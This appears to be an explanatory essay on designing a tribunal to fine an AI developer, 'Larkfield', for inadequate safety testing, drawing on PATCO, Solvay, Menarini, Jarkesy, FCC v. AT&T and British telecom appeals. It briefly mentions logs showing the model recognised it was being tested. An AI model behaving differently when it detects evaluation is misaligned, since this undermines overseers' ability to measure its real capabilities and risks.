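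Knowledge of this kind can be hard to distinguish from ordinary skill. An engineer who notices in the logs that the model had recognised a test is using her skill. If she remembers from her last job that other companies were already running two-day tests when Larkfield released its model, she is acting as a witness. The panel should put such remembered facts to both sides in writing, perhaps two weeks before the hearing ends, and consider their replies.

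Sometimes the panel can't put a fact that a technical adjudicator knows in evidence, because she learned it under a confidentiality agreement with her former employer. The panel must then decide without that fact or establish it another way. For example, it could ask every leading developer how long its tests ran at the time and put the answers in evidence.

### Private contacts

In 1981 a US agency had to decide whether to end the legal status of the air traffic controllers' union, which had called an illegal strike. During the case, Albert Shanker, the leader of a teachers' union, had dinner with his friend Leon Applewhaite, one of the agency's three members, and urged him not to punish the controllers' union so severely. In *PATCO v. FLRA* (1982), a federal appeals court disapproved of the dinner but let the agency's decision stand, partly because the agency had ruled against the controllers'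 union despite Shanker's appeal.

AI engineers are just as likely to have friends on both sides of a case. A member who hears something about Larkfield's testing over dinner should write it down and send it to both parties so they can answer it. The rule should also cover private contacts from government officials. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), another appeals court applied the American ban on private contacts to the president and White House staff. Courts may reconsider that ruling now that *Slaughter* has given presidents more control over commissioners.

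Members will also want to discuss hard cases with colleagues who are not on the panel. In *IWA v. Consolidated-Bathurst* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a labour board to discuss a panel's draft decision at a full board meeting, as long as the discussion kept to law and policy and left the panel free to decide. So an engineer from another panel could say how rigorously developers in general should test a model, but should not give her opinion of Larkfield's logs.

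### Trade secrets without secret evidence

Larkfield's main defence is that its tests matched what other developers were doing. Suppose the investigators obtain a competitor's logs, which show six weeks of testing, and the competitor objects to Larkfield seeing them.

The European Commission faced a similar problem when it accused two chemical companies, Solvay and ICI, of dividing up the market for soda ash. It withheld ICI documents that might have helped Solvay's defence. In *Solvay v Commission* (1995), the EU's lower court annulled the Commission's decision against Solvay. Confidentiality did not excuse the Commission, because it could have prepared copies without the business secrets.

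Many courts handle this with a confidentiality ring. Larkfield's outside lawyers and experts read the full logs and promise not to share them with the company. But this excludes Larkfield's own engineers, who could best explain why the comparison is unfair. The experts in the ring should agree on a summary for them that gives the length of each test, the number of attempts and the tools. If even a summary would reveal too much, the panel should decide without the competitor's logs.

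Instructions for breaking into a network are secret for a different reason. Larkfield already has them and can discuss them with the panel, but the public should not see them. The panel can close that part of the hearing and leave the instructions out of its published decision.

### Reasons a judge can check

The panel must also explain why it believed one expert and not another. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), a couple sued over a survey of a flat they had bought, and the experts disagreed about whether the flat had structural problems. The trial judge preferred one side's experts without properly explaining why. England's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, because the losing side could not tell whether the judge had made a mistake.

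"In the panel's expert opinion, three weeks was inadequate" would fail this test. The panel would do better to write that one success in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of 9%, and that Larkfield stopped every attempt early although its own logs showed the model was still making progress. The panel would also explain why it rejected the evidence of Larkfield's expert. A judge with no training in AI could then check each step against the record.

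### Menarini and full jurisdiction

A panel can run a perfect hearing and still lack independence, for example because a minister controls its budget. European human-rights law allows court review to make up for this lack of independence.

In 2003 Italy's competition authority fined A. Menarini Diagnostics, which sold diabetes tests, €6 million for fixing prices and sharing markets with other companies. Menarini argued that the Italian courts had never properly re-examined its case. In *A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that an authority that is not a court may impose such a fine if the company can then challenge it in a court with "full jurisdiction". That court must be able to consider every relevant question of fact and law and change the decision on any of them.

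The Strasbourg court found, by six votes to one, that Italy had met this requirement. The Italian courts had said they could check the facts and replace the fine, but could test the authority's technical assessments, such as its market definition, only for logic and coherence. One of them called this type of review "weak". But the majority looked at what those courts had done and thought they had examined the merits, including the technical assessments.

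Judge Pinto de Albuquerque disagreed. He counted more than 60 references to the authority's decision in one Italian judgment and more than 40 in the next, and concluded that the courts had mostly repeated that decision. Judge Sajó shared his view of the law but voted with the majority because he thought Italy's highest administrative court had done more than it admitted.

The dissent is more useful to someone designing an AI panel. Whether Larkfield's tests were long enough is a technical judgement. If a court checks that judgement only for logic, a panel under pressure from a minister can pass review by writing a logical decision. Review makes up for weak independence only if the court can replace the panel's technical judgement with its own, and for that it needs access to experts.

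The EU's courts have accepted a similar duty. Competition Policy International explains that in *Schindler*, a lift cartel case, the Court of Justice followed *Menarini*. The court upheld the EU's system of competition fines because EU judges can review the facts and the law, assess the evidence and alter the fine. Judges may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review.

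### Why Jarkesy won and AT&T lost

In the United States, the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil lawsuits, and in 2024 the Supreme Court applied it to the SEC's $300,000 fine on Jarkesy and his firm for securities fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains the reasoning. A fine is meant to punish, and juries traditionally heard cases of that kind. The claim also closely resembled ordinary fraud, which courts have dealt with since before the United States existed. The SEC therefore had to sue Jarkesy in court rather than fine him in its own proceedings.

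That seemed to endanger fines imposed by many other agencies, including the FCC. In 2024 the FCC had fined four mobile phone companies a total of nearly $200 million for failing to protect customers' location data. AT&T and Verizon relied on *Jarkesy* to challenge their fines, but lost by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T* on 4 June 2026.

| | SEC fine on Jarkesy | FCC fine on AT&T |
|---|---|---|
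| Amount | $300,000 | $57.3 million |
| Could the agency collect without a jury trial? | Yes, for example from wages | No |
| Weight of the agency's findings in court | Considerable | None, if the company refuses to pay and waits for a trial |
| Supreme Court | Unlawful | Lawful |

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company can ignore an FCC fine. The unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the FCC may not hold it against the company in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove its case to a jury as though the FCC had never decided anything. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FCC can order a fine without a jury because the order settles nothing.

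The FCC won, but its order is now little more than a formal opinion, and the Justice Department may have priorities other than suing to collect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *CJ Roberts Agrees with AT&T and Verizon, But Rules For FCC* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, predicts that companies will refuse to pay and that the FCC cannot afford to take them all to court. *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts instead that long investigations and published findings will push many companies into settling. Whether companies pay will depend largely on how often the Justice Department sues.

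Some critics think the ruling still gives the agency too much influence. Notice & Comment's *After FCC v. AT&T* (2026) argues that the later trial will not really start afresh, because the FCC's detailed findings will already have shaped the case. The worry is reasonable for a judge who has read the order, but less so for a jury, since the judge can probably keep the order out of the trial.

Companies that have already paid are in the worst position. The FCC's order stated that AT&T "IS LIABLE", and AT&T argues that this misled it into paying. The Supreme Court left the question of a refund open. *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in September the FCC told a lower court that it could not order a refund on the ground that AT&T was misled. Verizon asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the wording of its opinion, but the Court refused, according to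 Law360's *Justices Won't Reconsider Verizon's $47M FCC Fine*. Only Justice Thomas, the lone dissenter, would have given the companies another chance. A regulator that copies the FCC's model should state on the first page of an order that the company need not pay before a trial.

### Which American AI fines would need a jury

Since Jarkesy, lower courts have distinguished detailed safety codes from general duties that resemble traditional kinds of lawsuit. One federal appeals court let the aviation regulator use its own proceedings to impose fines over the transport of flammable paint, because the rules were technical instructions unknown to traditional law. Another court said the FCC's claim against AT&T closely resembled a negligence claim. In March 2026 the same court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could not use its own proceedings even to order the software company Intuit to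 stop deceptive advertising.

A duty to test "adequately" closely resembles negligence. A rule that developers must run at least 100 attempts of 48 hours each, with a specified set of tools, is more like the paint rules. Engineers on an American panel would therefore be more likely to keep the power to fine if the regulator wrote detailed rules first. But such rules go out of date quickly, and a company could follow them exactly and still miss an obvious danger.

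The Supreme Court may soon change this. On 10 November 2026 it heard the case of Sun Valley Orchards, a farm that the Labor Department had fined over conditions for migrant workers. NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reports that the justices seemed divided. The government's lawyer said that sending all civil penalties to the courts would be "kind of the nuclear option" and leave many violations unpunished.

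### Who decides what "adequate" means

A court can reject an agency's reading of the law even where the agency has the power to decide the case. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Environmental Law Reporter's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* notes that this includes technical questions within an agency's expertise.

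CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) explains that courts still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices that are reasonable and supported by the record. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion. If a statute requires testing "to the standard the commission sets", a judge will mainly check that the commission stayed within its powers and acted reasonably. If the statute just requires "adequate" testing, the judge will decide whether that means matching other developers.

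Canada has moved in a similar direction. In *Southam*, a case about Vancouver-area newspapers, the Competition Tribunal found that daily and community papers did not compete closely for advertising. An appeal court substituted its own view of the market. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the tribunal's decision in 1997. Justice Iacobucci admitted that he might have given more weight to the evidence of competition, but he thought a court should overturn such an economic judgement only if it was unreasonable.

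In *Vavilov* (2019), the same court largely stopped treating expertise as a reason for deference when a statute gives the parties a right of appeal. Judges hearing such an appeal now decide questions of law afresh, but they overturn findings of fact, and usually applications of law to facts, only for a clear and important error. A Canadian court would therefore decide for itself what "adequate" means, but would probably accept the engineers' view that three weeks fell short of it.

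### British telecom appeals

Britain has tried both deep and shallow review of Ofcom, its communications regulator. From 2003, telecom companies could appeal against Ofcom's decisions "on the merits", which meant that the Competition Appeal Tribunal, with its mix of lawyers and other experts, could decide whether Ofcom was right. Ministers came to think that this made appeals too long and expensive, and encouraged large companies to challenge anything they disliked. They also feared that it made Ofcom timid. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review instead, under which it mainly considers whether a decision was lawful, rational and fairly made. Telecom companies objected that Ofcom's economic mistakes would go uncorrected.

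One of the last big appeals under the old rules supports the companies. Ofcom wanted BT to rent unlit optical fibre to its competitors. In 2017 the tribunal found that Ofcom had wrongly defined the market for fast business lines, and the plan failed. Under judicial review, the tribunal might well have found Ofcom's definition debatable but rational.

Ofcom has since done well on appeal. Virgin Media lost its appeal against a £7 million fine for overcharging customers who left early, and in 2022 CityFibre, which builds fibre networks, failed to overturn a decision about BT's prices. These are too few cases to show whether Ofcom's decisions were sound or the tribunal could no longer look closely enough to find the mistakes.

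It is also unclear how much time the reform saved. Ofcom fined Royal Mail £50 million in August 2018 under competition law, which still allowed companies a full appeal on the merits. Even with full review, the tribunal rejected Royal Mail's appeal about 15 months later. Virgin Media's appeal, under the new and lighter standard, took roughly as long. Two cases are too few to prove much, but full review was not obviously slower.

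Britain therefore sensibly treats the largest competition fines more carefully than most telecom decisions. Judicial review is usually enough when an AI regulator sets a general testing standard, because that is a policy choice. But when the regulator finds that Larkfield broke the standard and fines it €30 million, the company should be able to argue on appeal that the finding is wrong.

### Three designs for an AI fine

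The panel's fine on Larkfield could work in three ways.

| Design | Speed | Use of expertise | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding at once, deferential review | Quick to collect | High, since the panel's findings usually stand | Poor if the panel lacks independence |
| Binding, full review | Final answer may take another year or two | High only if the reviewing body has experts | Good |
| Not binding until trial | Slow, and a trial may never happen | Low, since the jury starts again | Good for the company, poor for people who need the law enforced |

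A binding fine with deferential review can still take years. An in-house judge ruled on Jarkesy's case in 2014, but the SEC did not issue its final order until 2020, according to Open Casebook. This design also relies almost entirely on the panel's own independence. It would be reasonable for small fines, such as a penalty for handing over documents late.

The FCC's design rewards delay. Suppose the panel fines Larkfield $30 million, the Justice Department sues in half of such cases and wins 80% of those, and Larkfield pays after five years without interest if it loses. At an interest rate of 5%, the fine's expected cost to Larkfield is only about $9.4 million on the day the panel announces it. A company worried about its reputation might still pay, but one used to bad publicity would probably wait. Congress would also have spent a lot on engineers whose findings carry no weight at the trial,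 although the regulator's investigators could still give evidence.

Full review can also waste expertise when generalist judges reconsider technical questions. In the earlier example, a panel of one judge and two engineers got 92% of these questions right. On the same assumptions, three generalist judges working without help would get 65% right. Real judges would read the panel's reasons and hear experts, so the gap would be smaller, but sending the appeal to a tribunal with its own technical members is safer.

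For most countries, a binding fine with full review by such a tribunal is the best of the three. Larkfield should not have to pay €30 million before the appeal, but it should provide a bank guarantee and pay interest if it loses, so that it gains nothing by waiting. If the panel orders Larkfield to restrict the model for safety reasons, the order should take effect immediately, and a judge should be able to suspend it within days if Larkfield shows that the order is probably wrong. The researchers should also have a right to appeal.

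Designers of an American regulator have less choice. If the courts treat inadequate testing as a modern form of negligence, a fine will need either a jury or the company's agreement. The Congressional Research Service describes a proposal to get that agreement by letting the company choose at the start between the agency and a federal court. Larkfield might well choose the agency's panel of engineers, because it would be quicker and cheaper than a jury trial. But companies would be most willing to choose the panel when they expected it to be lenient, so the regulator should publish how often companies win in each forum.

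If Larkfield loses before the appeal tribunal, it should be able to appeal to a higher court only on questions of law. That court might have to decide what "adequate" means, but it would not need to re-examine the logs. If it decided the word means doing what a careful developer would have done, and the tribunal had already found that such a developer would have run longer tests, the fine would stand.
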